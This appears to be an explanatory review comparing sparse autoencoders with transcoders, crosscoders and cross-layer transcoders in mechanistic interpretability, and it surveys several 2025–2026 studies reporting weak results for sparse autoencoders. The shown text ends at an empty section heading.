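# Whether transcoders, crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders count as the same method as sparse autoencoders

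## Four tools built on one template

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behavior by the calculations inside it. Much of the field's work since 2023 relies on sparse dictionary learning, in which researchers train an auxiliary network to express the signals inside a language model as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. They hope that each direction will stand for something a person can name. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common such tool. The transcoder, the crosscoder and the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) followed in 2024 and 2025.

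The idea behind the four tools is older than language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to neuroscientists who suspected that the brain keeps only a few signals active at a time, and to signal-processing engineers who wrote a signal as the sum of a few items from an oversized dictionary.

Since 2025, several groups have reported that SAEs do worse than hoped. Researchers disagree about whether those reports also count against the other three tools, and the answer depends on what the four have in common and how they differ.

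### Activations, layers and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Such a list, taken at any point in the calculation, is an activation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every token has one running list that passes through the layers in order. Researchers call it the residual stream. A layer consists of an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's list separately. Both add their output to the stream and leave in place what was there before. With x for the stream at the start of a layer:

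```
x_mid  = x + attention(x)
x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)
```

The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's initial list and every output so far, so researchers say sublayers "read from" it and "write to" it. The model also rescales the stream to a standard size before each sublayer (normalisation), a step not shown in the two equations.

Inside the MLP, one matrix maps the token's list of numbers to a larger number of neurons. Each neuron applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. A second matrix then maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. Early interpretability work studied neurons one by one, but most turn out to be polysemantic, meaning that each responds strongly to several unrelated things.

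The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more that are nearly at right angles. A network that uses only a few of its concepts on any one token can therefore represent far more than d concepts, with slight interference between them. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

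If the hypothesis holds, researchers should look for directions. A feature here means something the model itself represents or uses. The auxiliary network learns its own units, which *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls latents to distinguish them from the model's features. Many other researchers use "feature" for both, which hides the possibility that a latent matches no feature.

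### The template

All four tools have an encoder, which turns an input into latents, and a decoder, which turns the latents into a prediction:

```
latents:     z = σ(W_enc · input + b_enc)
prediction:  ŷ = W_dec · z + b_dec
loss:        ‖target − ŷ‖² + λ · (sparsity term)
```

W_enc and W_dec are matrices, and b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets. The function σ sets most latents to 0. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimize the loss, and λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes using many latents at once.

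Each latent has two vectors. Its encoder vector is a row of W_enc, and the dot product of this vector with the input determines the latent's value, which is how strongly it fires. Its decoder vector is a column of W_dec. The tool multiplies the decoder vector by the latent's value and adds the result to the prediction.

A dictionary usually has many more latents than its input has dimensions. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for the Qwen-3 family of models, have 163,840 latents each. Without a sparsity constraint, a dictionary that large could reproduce its target in endless ways, most of them as hard to interpret as the neurons. The constraint makes the decomposition informative. Researchers measure sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active on a token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 10 million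 latents on an 18-layer model and reached an L0 of 88.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) writes the template as a single optimisation problem with the input and target left unspecified. Specifying them gives the individual tools.

| Tool | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | An activation | The same activation |
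| Transcoder | The input of one MLP | The output of that MLP |
| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers or models | The same activations, all from one set of latents |
| CLT | The inputs of all the MLPs, with each latent reading at one layer | The outputs of all the MLPs, with each latent writing to its own layer and later ones |

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

An SAE takes in an activation and reconstructs that same activation. Researchers can train one on any activation the model produces. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in every layer of the Gemma 3 models: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP.

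A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) gave transcoders their first thorough test in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, where they describe the transcoder as a variant of the SAE that differs only in its training objective.

A toy case shows how much that change of objective alters what a latent contains. Take a stream of two dimensions and an MLP that turns the input (1,0) into the output (0,2). An SAE on the MLP's output receives (0,2) and must return (0,2). One latent is enough, with encoder vector (0,1) and decoder vector (0,1):

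```
z = ReLU((0,1) · (0,2)) = 2        ŷ = 2 × (0,1) = (0,2)
```

A transcoder for the same MLP receives (1,0) and must return (0,2). It can use the same decoder vector, but its encoder vector has to be (2,0):

```
z = ReLU((2,0) · (1,0)) = 2        ŷ = 2 × (0,1) = (0,2)
```

Both predictions are perfect and both latents write in the direction (0,1), but only the transcoder's latent also encodes that an input along the first axis activates it.

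Suppose a different MLP produces (0,2) from (−1,0), and this input is as frequent as the old one. The outputs have not changed, so an SAE trained on them is the same as before, but the transcoder's encoder vector flips to (−2,0). Two networks that compute different things can therefore have the same SAE on their outputs but different transcoders.

One could train a second SAE on the MLP's input and try to connect the two, but Dunefsky and colleagues explain why this is difficult. The path from an SAE latent before the MLP to one after it runs through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection changes with the text. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a latent for Polish surnames helps activate a later latent. The experiment wouldn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect in another sentence, or whether Polish surnames always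 do. With a transcoder, one can compute the fixed part of the connection directly from the learned vectors.

The change of target also has smaller technical consequences. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the report on Google's release of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models, states that "Transcoders are not autoencoders" and lists two departures from the SAE training recipe. The Google researchers no longer initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and they no longer subtracted the decoder's bias from the input. Both steps assume that the input and target are the same kind of vector.

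McDougall and colleagues go a step further with skip transcoders, which add a direct linear route from input to prediction:

```
ŷ = W_dec · z + b_dec + W_skip · input
```

The direct route handles the linear part of what the MLP does, and the latents model the rest. An SAE could not have such a route because its input is also its target. The route would copy the input to the output, leaving the latents nothing to learn.

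### How σ keeps most latents at zero

Four versions of σ dominate the literature:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty turns negative values into 0 and adds the sum of all latent values to the loss.
- TopK keeps the K largest values on each token and sets the rest to 0.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, K per token on average, so that a difficult token can have more active latents than an easy one.
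- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets values below it to 0 and leaves values above it unchanged.

The L1 penalty also makes latent activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. In the toy case, the transcoder's loss is (2 − z)² for the error plus λz for the latent, which is smallest at z = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent's value is 1.9 instead of 2. TopK and JumpReLU largely avoid shrinkage because they separate selecting which latents are active from estimating how active they are.

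Any of these functions can be used with any of the four tools, which complicates comparisons. If an older SAE with an L1 penalty and a newer transcoder with TopK give different results, the cause could be the type of tool or the sparsity function. One variant of TopK, however, divides a fixed number of active latents among layers, which a tool that works on a single layer cannot do. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pools the latents of all 36 layers of the model Qwen3-8B-Base and keeps the 360 with the highest scores on each token. Most of the layers from the 10th to the 22nd, where reconstruction is hard, end up with 12 to 14 active latents on average, and the last layer with fewer than one.

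### Crosscoders

In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed crosscoders partly because separate SAEs at each layer learn the same features repeatedly. Sublayers only add to the residual stream, so a feature that appears in one layer tends to persist in the following ones. In their illustration, two features each last through five layers and combine into a third that is present in three of them. Separate SAEs would produce 13 latents, while an ideal crosscoder would produce three. Lindsey and colleagues also suspected that models build some features across several layers in parallel, so that no single layer holds the whole feature, which they call cross-layer superposition.

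A crosscoder has an encoder and a decoder for every layer but only one set of latents. With a_l for the activation at layer l:

```
z   = ReLU(Σ_l W_enc[l] · a_l + b_enc)
â_l = W_dec[l] · z + b_dec[l]        for every layer l
```

The loss adds up the squared errors of all the layers. Its sparsity term penalizes each latent by its value times the combined length of its decoder vectors, so the penalty is larger for a latent that writes strongly to many layers than for one that writes to a few. *fmxcoders* (2026) replaces the ReLU with a sparsifying function such as TopK or BatchTopK. The index l can also run over models instead of layers, which lets researchers compare two networks.

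This basic crosscoder is acausal. Its latents read from every layer, so information from a late layer can help reconstruct an early one, which never happens in the network itself. In a weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads from only one layer and reconstructs that layer and later ones. McDougall and colleagues released such crosscoders for Gemma 3, each covering four layers between 25% and 85% of the way through the model. In a strictly causal crosscoder, each latent predicts only what the network computes after the point it reads from.

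Lindsey and colleagues regard SAEs and transcoders as special cases of the crosscoder. With only one layer, the formulas above become those of an SAE. They also built a hybrid whose latents read the residual stream before an MLP and must reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output, which amounts to an SAE and a transcoder with shared latents. The tools therefore lie on a continuous range of designs, and researchers can train something in between.

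### Cross-layer transcoders

The CLT applies the cross-layer idea to transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues reported preliminary trials in 2024, and Ameisen and colleagues developed the tool fully the year after. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer, just as in an ordinary transcoder, and may write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The prediction for the MLP at layer l is a sum over all the layers up to it:

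```
z_k = JumpReLU(W_enc[k] · x_k)
ŷ_l = W_dec[1→l] · z_1 + W_dec[2→l] · z_2 + … + W_dec[l→l] · z_l
```

*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), gives one encoder formula for both ordinary transcoders and CLTs, and a separate decoding formula for each.

All the layers train together because the prediction for layer 20, for example, depends jointly on the latents of layers 1 to 20. The sparsity term in Ameisen and colleagues' version multiplies each latent's value by the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one, then applies tanh. This function levels off, so increasing a latent that is already strongly active raises the penalty only slightly.

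Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers. One transcoder per layer means 26 decoders. In a CLT, the latents of layer 1 need 26 decoders, those of layer 2 need 25, and so on down to a single one for layer 26:

```
26 + 25 + … + 1 = 26 × 27 / 2 = 351
```

Including its 26 encoders, the CLT has 377 large matrices, while the per-layer transcoders have 52. The CLT therefore has about seven times as many parameters for the same number of latents, and this ratio grows with the number of layers. The larger size has limited which CLTs have been trained. McDougall and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders for all five sizes of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters, but trained CLTs only for the two smallest, at 270 million and 1 billion.

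The extra decoders make explanations shorter. On a prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path from the input tokens to the answer took 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders of the same total size.

### From a replacement model to an attribution graph

A transcoder can replace an MLP because it needs only the MLP's input, whereas an SAE on the MLP's output needs the MLP to run first. Ameisen and colleagues used this property to build a replacement model, a copy of the network in which CLT latents replace every MLP and the attention sublayers are unchanged. They tested their best CLT for the 18-layer model on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in half of the cases.

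That match is too loose for studying a particular answer, so they made a closer copy for each prompt. They ran the original model on the prompt, recorded its attention patterns and how much each normalisation step rescaled the residual stream, and fixed both at those values in the copy. At every layer and token, they then added the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's prediction. The copy reproduces the original's outputs on that prompt exactly, but it may use a different mechanism to produce them.

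Freezing also makes the arithmetic simple. Apart from the σ of each latent, everything left in the copy is linear, so the influence of one latent on another is a plain product:

```
influence = value of the source × (its decoder vector · the target's encoder vector)
```

This covers the direct route on one token. Routes through attention include another linear step from the frozen attention sublayers. A CLT latent's influence is the sum of its effects through all the layers it writes to before the target.

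After the toy MLP adds (0,2), the stream holds (1,2). A later latent with the encoder vector (1,3) then has a total input of 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 7. Suppose the shrinkage described above leaves the transcoder's latent at 1.9. That latent accounts for 1.9 × 3 = 5.7 of the total, and the original (1,0) accounts for 1. The remaining 0.3 comes from the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder failed to predict.

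An attribution graph gives this account for every active latent on a prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the candidate output tokens and the errors, and its arrows show the influences between them. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so they mark where the explanation stops. A raw graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They typically keep a tenth of the nodes and lose about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained.

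One of their graphs shows how the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path leads from the words "plays" and "sport" to latents that raise the odds of every sport. Another leads from the name to latents related to basketball, which raise the odds of "basketball" and lower those of "football". When the researchers suppressed the latents on either path in the original model, the odds of "basketball" changed a great deal and the other path changed much less, as expected from the graph.

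An SAE does not produce a graph of this kind by itself, but Zhuo and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that SAEs, transcoders and CLTs "differ only in their inputs and outputs". How much those differences matter is in dispute. Most of the published failures concern SAEs, while much of the newer work on circuits relies on transcoders and CLTs. It therefore matters which findings about SAEs give good reason to expect the same problems in a transcoder, a crosscoder or a CLT before anyone has tested for them.

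## The negative results on sparse autoencoders and what each one tested

Most of the case against SAEs rests on six studies that appeared between January 2025 and 2026. Three compared SAEs with simpler tools on practical tasks, such as detecting a concept in a model's activations or steering what the model writes. The other three tested whether the latents match anything the model uses. Those tests had to be indirect because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against.

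### Detecting a concept

The standard tool for detecting a concept is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from texts with the concept and texts without it, then train a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. They usually evaluate the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

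One can also train the classifier on an SAE's latents. With x for the activation, x̂ for the SAE's reconstruction, z_j for the value of latent j and d_j for its decoder vector:

```
dense probe on the activation:       w · x
dense probe on the reconstruction:   w · x̂ = Σ_j (w · d_j) z_j + constant
sparse probe:                        Σ_j v_j z_j   over k chosen latents only
```

The second line shows that a probe on the reconstruction is a weighted sum of latents. A sparse probe can't use whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, or any latent outside the chosen k. It might still beat a dense probe, mainly because a dense probe can fit accidental patterns in its training texts, and a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents might not.

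In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this idea on harmful requests. They read the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of a 9-billion-parameter Google model, and used the JumpReLU SAEs Google released for it. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Both sets included some harmful requests disguised with text meant to get past the model's refusals and some harmless requests disguised with alarming wording. The test prompts used disguises that the training prompts did not, so a probe that had only learned the surface features of its training examples would do badly.

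The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not separate the training examples. About 20 latents could, and they also handled new prompts of the familiar kind, but they did clearly worse than the dense probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected them to have an advantage there. Google had trained the SAEs on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on the model's own conversations, so the team fine-tuned them on chat data, which closed about half the gap.

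Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction. On familiar prompts, these did almost as well as probes trained on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts they scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after fine-tuning. Some of the information that helps a probe generalise is therefore in the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct.

The comparison slightly understated the SAEs' usefulness. While inspecting latents, the team noticed that one for question marks separated the two classes well, because only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed cues like this before the final experiments, so the dense probes also benefited from a cleanup that the SAEs had made easier.

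The team could not say why the sparse probes performed worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. The SAE may have missed the right concepts or learned them badly. It may also represent accidental patterns as sparsely as real ones, in which case sparsity would not make a probe more likely to rely on the real ones. The team nonetheless gave SAE research a lower priority and was also pessimistic about the techniques built on it.

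A single task may suit one method, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, including identifying front-page headlines and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They also worked mainly at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with JumpReLU SAEs, and they repeated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B with TopK SAEs. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods trained on the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

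Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data and only then looks at the test score. Training many SAE probes and reporting the best test score could favour SAEs by accident, because the test data would then have been used to choose the probe. They ran the simulation with and without SAE probes among the options. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

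They then made the tasks harder in ways that might favour a small set of meaningful latents. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, reduced one class to as little as 5% of the data, flipped up to half of the labels, and tested on a different kind of text from the training text. The simulation requires trustworthy validation data, so for flipped labels and changed text they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. On average, SAEs did not improve results under any of these conditions.

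In one case, a latent used to detect the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English prompts and 0.64 after the prompts were translated into French. The latent responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one, so its description, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found SAE probes slightly ahead of the alternatives, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to explain why their results differed. An SAE probe that used only the last token beat the other methods on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the probe used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, as in the Anthropic work, while the other methods still used only the last token. When the other methods could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%. In an informal write-up, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh, who led the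 research, recalled that promising results for SAEs tended to disappear when they looked harder for a strong baseline.

SAEs did better at exposing errors in the data. One latent appeared to detect ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset turned out to be mislabelled. On those sentences, the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. But the regression probe could also be used to find the mislabelled sentences. The main advantage of SAEs was convenience, since public tools for browsing their latents already existed.

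A commenter on Subhash and Josh's post doubted that even an ideal SAE would pass this test, because the model might represent a concept cleanly at some layer other than the 20th, or only as a combination of many features. Dense methods can still combine many weak signals, whereas a sparse probe needs a few strong ones. Another participant accepted the point about layers in principle but expected it to make little difference. The study is good evidence that SAEs are a poor choice for building classifiers, but the objection makes it weaker evidence about how well they describe the model.

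### Steering, and the trouble with labels

Steering is a more direct test of whether a latent matters to the model, because researchers change the activations and observe the effect. With an SAE, they typically add a multiple of the latent's decoder vector to the residual stream while the model generates text. If the latent represents the Golden Gate Bridge, the model should start writing about the bridge.

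*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on both detection and steering. It used 500 concepts for each of four places in the residual stream, two in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and two in that of Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs were again Google's JumpReLU ones. The concepts came from a catalogue of short labels that a language model had written for the SAEs' latents. For each concept, a language model generated texts with and without it, and the supervised methods learned from 144 of these examples.

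For steering, another language model graded each response 0, 1 or 2 on three counts: whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

```
score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)
```

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A single 0 makes the whole score 0, so a method gains nothing by forcing the concept into gibberish. Averaged over the four places, the results were:

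| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

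The last two rows separate faults in the labels from faults in the dictionary. A latent chosen by its label detected the concept poorly, scoring 0.695. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to find the best latent for the concept, the score rose to 0.917, so much of the fault in detection lay in the labels rather than the dictionary. The tests also weren't very demanding, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

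The better choice of latent did not improve steering. The latent that best detects a concept is not necessarily the one that makes the model write about it. Detection and steering results also differed for the linear probe, which was close to the top at detection but well below the SAEs at steering. Wu and colleagues accept that the automatic labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas, account for at least part of the SAEs' poor results.

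Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up on the labels by matching latents in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users of 11 Stack Exchange forums had given their posts. They gave a latent the tag "baseball", for example, if it was active on most posts with that tag and on few others. They discarded latents that scored low on a measure of influence over the model's output and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these latents came close to LoRA's reference score on the same benchmark but stayed below prompting.

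Jørgensen and Hansen's result partly corrects AxBench. They searched the dictionary for latents with a clear tag and a strong effect, but someone who wants to steer towards a concept chosen in advance has to accept the nearest latent available, even if its effect is weak. Their method also depends on labelled data, and working without labels was supposed to be the advantage of an SAE.

### Interpretability scores and random networks

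Researchers have no list of true features to check latents against, so they often rely on automated interpretability scores. A language model generates a description of a latent from passages that activate it. A model then uses the description to predict where else the latent is active, and the score is the accuracy of those predictions. A high score shows that the latent follows a describable pattern in text, but it doesn't show that the network learned that pattern.

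Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs trained on ordinary language models with SAEs trained on networks that had learned nothing. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The networks that had learned nothing were either copies of these models with random numbers in place of their weights, or the models as they stood before any training. In a control condition, the network received fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

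The interpretability scores for random and trained networks were similar, and both were far from the control's. Standard measures of reconstruction gave much the same picture. Heap and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which starts from the idea that text itself consists of a few active ingredients out of many. Write an input x as a mixture of a few active items z with directions D, and multiply it by a random matrix W:

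```
x   = D · z + noise
W·x = (W·D) · z + W · noise
```

The random matrix W changes the directions from D to W·D, but the same few items are active. An SAE trained on the matrix's output can therefore find latents that respond to recognisable things, even though the network has added nothing. Nonlinear layers complicate the argument, and the researchers' toy experiments suggest that random nonlinear layers may even make activations sparser.

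One measure did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely its activity spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers hold more abstract features. In random networks most latents were active on only one or a few tokens at every layer.

The first version of the paper concluded that SAEs offer limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In later revisions, the researchers changed the title and limited the claim to the scores. They now say that SAEs on trained models may well capture meaningful features, but that a high average score is not enough to prove it. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim, since the token measure showed a difference that the scores did not.

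Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the experiment by keeping the trained language model and making part of the SAE random. They froze the decoder vectors at their random starting values in one version and the encoder vectors in another. A third "soft-frozen" version let each decoder vector move only while its cosine similarity to its starting value stayed at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.) They trained these SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, using several activation functions.

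The partly random SAEs performed nearly as well as fully trained ones. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, and 0.69 on probing with a single latent, compared with 0.72. On causal editing, which tries to change one fact about a subject (such as the country Paris is in) while preserving others, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

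These pairs of numbers make the random SAEs look somewhat better than they are, because the numbers don't all come from the same version. The 0.69 on probing comes from the version with a fixed random decoder, which scored only 0.55 on causal editing. The 0.73 on causal editing comes from the soft-frozen version, which scored 0.66 on probing. Trained SAEs were significantly better than the random versions in 21 of 30 statistical comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. They were better every time on reconstruction.

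"Soft-frozen" also allows more learning than the name suggests. A vector of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in an entirely new direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Each decoder vector can therefore move substantially towards a feature, and the encoder's training is unrestricted. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, probing fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. Those scores are still high enough to support their main point, that good results on these tests don't prove an SAE has found the model's features. They present this as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a judgment of the method.

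### Known features and different starting points

The same researchers also tested SAEs on artificial activations, for which they knew the true features. They created 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 active features. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity to some decoder vector was above 0.8.

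In the simpler setting, where every feature was equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (the last of which train nested dictionaries of increasing size) recovered almost none. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. Those three types still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which might be mistaken for success on real data.

In the harder setting, a few features were common and most were rare, as seems to be the case in real models. All four types now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

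BatchTopK and TopK SAEs differ only in how they apply the limit on active latents, yet BatchTopK failed almost completely while TopK succeeded almost completely. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves training less room to settle on a different solution. TopK SAEs also reconstruct activations, so reconstruction by itself can't explain why the other types failed.

TopK's advantage may not extend to language models. On real activations, partly random TopK SAEs again came close to fully trained ones. TopK was also one of the weaker choices in a test of whether SAEs learn the same latents when trained twice.

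In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether two SAEs trained on the same activations learn the same features. The two SAEs should agree if a network has one true set of features and SAEs find it. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK SAEs, with 32,768 latents each, on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M. The SAEs in each pair were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

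Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to match every latent in one SAE with a latent in the other. The algorithm maximized the average similarity between partners, and they ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By that standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

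The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the second SAE had nothing similar. Any single SAE is therefore likely to miss features that another run would have found.

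Agreement also fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active at a time, and rose with longer training. SAEs that used ReLU with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of that ReLU type, with smaller dictionaries, had reported that over 90% of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations but not a complete or universal list of features. High agreement would not have proved that the list was complete or universal, since two SAEs can make the same mistake.

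TopK did best when the features were known, but its results agreed less across seeds than those of an older method. A fair comparison between an SAE and a transcoder therefore has to use the same activation function in both.

Where in the model an SAE is trained also matters. Of the six studies, only Paulo and Belrose's relied mainly on SAEs trained on MLP outputs, the signal that transcoders predict.

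| Study | What the SAEs read | Type of SAE | Claim under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Residual stream | JumpReLU | A few latents detect harmful intent more reliably than a dense probe when prompts change |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Residual stream | JumpReLU, with TopK as a check | Latents help a classifier when data are scarce or flawed |
| Wu and colleagues | Residual stream | JumpReLU | Labelled latents detect and steer concepts as well as simpler methods |
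| Heap and colleagues | Residual stream | TopK | High interpretability scores reflect what a network has learned |
| Paulo and Belrose | Mainly MLP outputs | Mainly TopK | SAE training finds one objective set of features |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Artificial data and the residual stream | Several | Good scores show that an SAE has found true features |

### What a loss to a simpler method shows

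The DeepMind results started an argument on the social network X about what such failures are evidence against. Sam Marks, first author of an earlier paper that used SAE latents to remove a gender bias from a classifier, thought DeepMind had drawn the wrong lesson from its probes. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations into perfectly clear concepts with nothing missing, a sparse probe on its latents might not generalise much better than a dense one. The experiment tested the claim that classifiers do better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that claim could be false no matter how good the SAE is.

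Marks proposed sorting the evidence by whether it counts against SAEs in particular or against interpretability as a whole. He put poor reconstruction and vague latents in the first group. When an ordinary method beats an SAE at some task, in his view, this usually shows that the task did not need interpretability, which lowers the value of the whole field. He counted linear probes as ordinary methods as long as researchers use them only to classify and never examine the direction the probes learn.

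Neel Nanda, a co-author of both the DeepMind post and the study of 113 tasks, replied that the harmful-request experiment was only one of his reasons. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, and researchers kept finding defects in SAEs, including missing features and latents that fail to activate when they should. The few successes seemed narrow or contrived, and he thought they should have been easier to find if the method were as good as people had hoped. He also defended the experiment, saying he would have been satisfied with a sparse probe that did slightly worse than the dense one, but a large gap suggested that the SAE had not found the right concepts.

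Marks accepted much of this evidence as reasonable but thought some of it should count against interpretability in general. Arthur Conmy, another co-author of the DeepMind post, agreed with most of what Marks wrote but still thought SAEs were underperforming given the effort the field had put into them, even counting the progress on CLTs announced that day.

Marks would accept as fair a different probing experiment, in which people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to this, with a language model instead of people. The model ranked latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and the researchers dropped the low-ranked ones. On two tasks with changed text, this raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than changing the text had lowered it.

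The DeepMind data also show a fault in SAEs themselves, by Marks's own standard. The dense probe was less accurate on unfamiliar prompts when it used the SAE reconstruction, and that comparison does not depend on a preference for sparse classifiers. This loss of accuracy was small compared with the failure of single latents, so poor reconstruction explains only part of the result.

His distinction affects what to expect from the newer tools. If a dense probe wins because the task is easy without interpretability, a transcoder is no more likely to beat it than an SAE is. If the SAE lost because of what it discards or how it divides up the activation, a transcoder could do better, provided its different training target changes that. His objection does not apply to the tests with artificial data or different seeds, because those tests did not compare SAEs with a simpler method.

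## The arguments for one method and for several

In the post that reported the harmful-request experiment, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind treated these tools as variants of one technique, extending their pessimism about SAEs to "SAE based techniques (transcoders, crosscoders, etc)". They thought none of these was likely to be a game changer soon, and plausibly none ever would be. Olah, by contrast, thought that transcoders served a different purpose from SAEs. Five months after the DeepMind post, in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), he described the step from SAEs to transcoders as a radical change that he and his colleagues at Anthropic had underappreciated.

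### The case for one method

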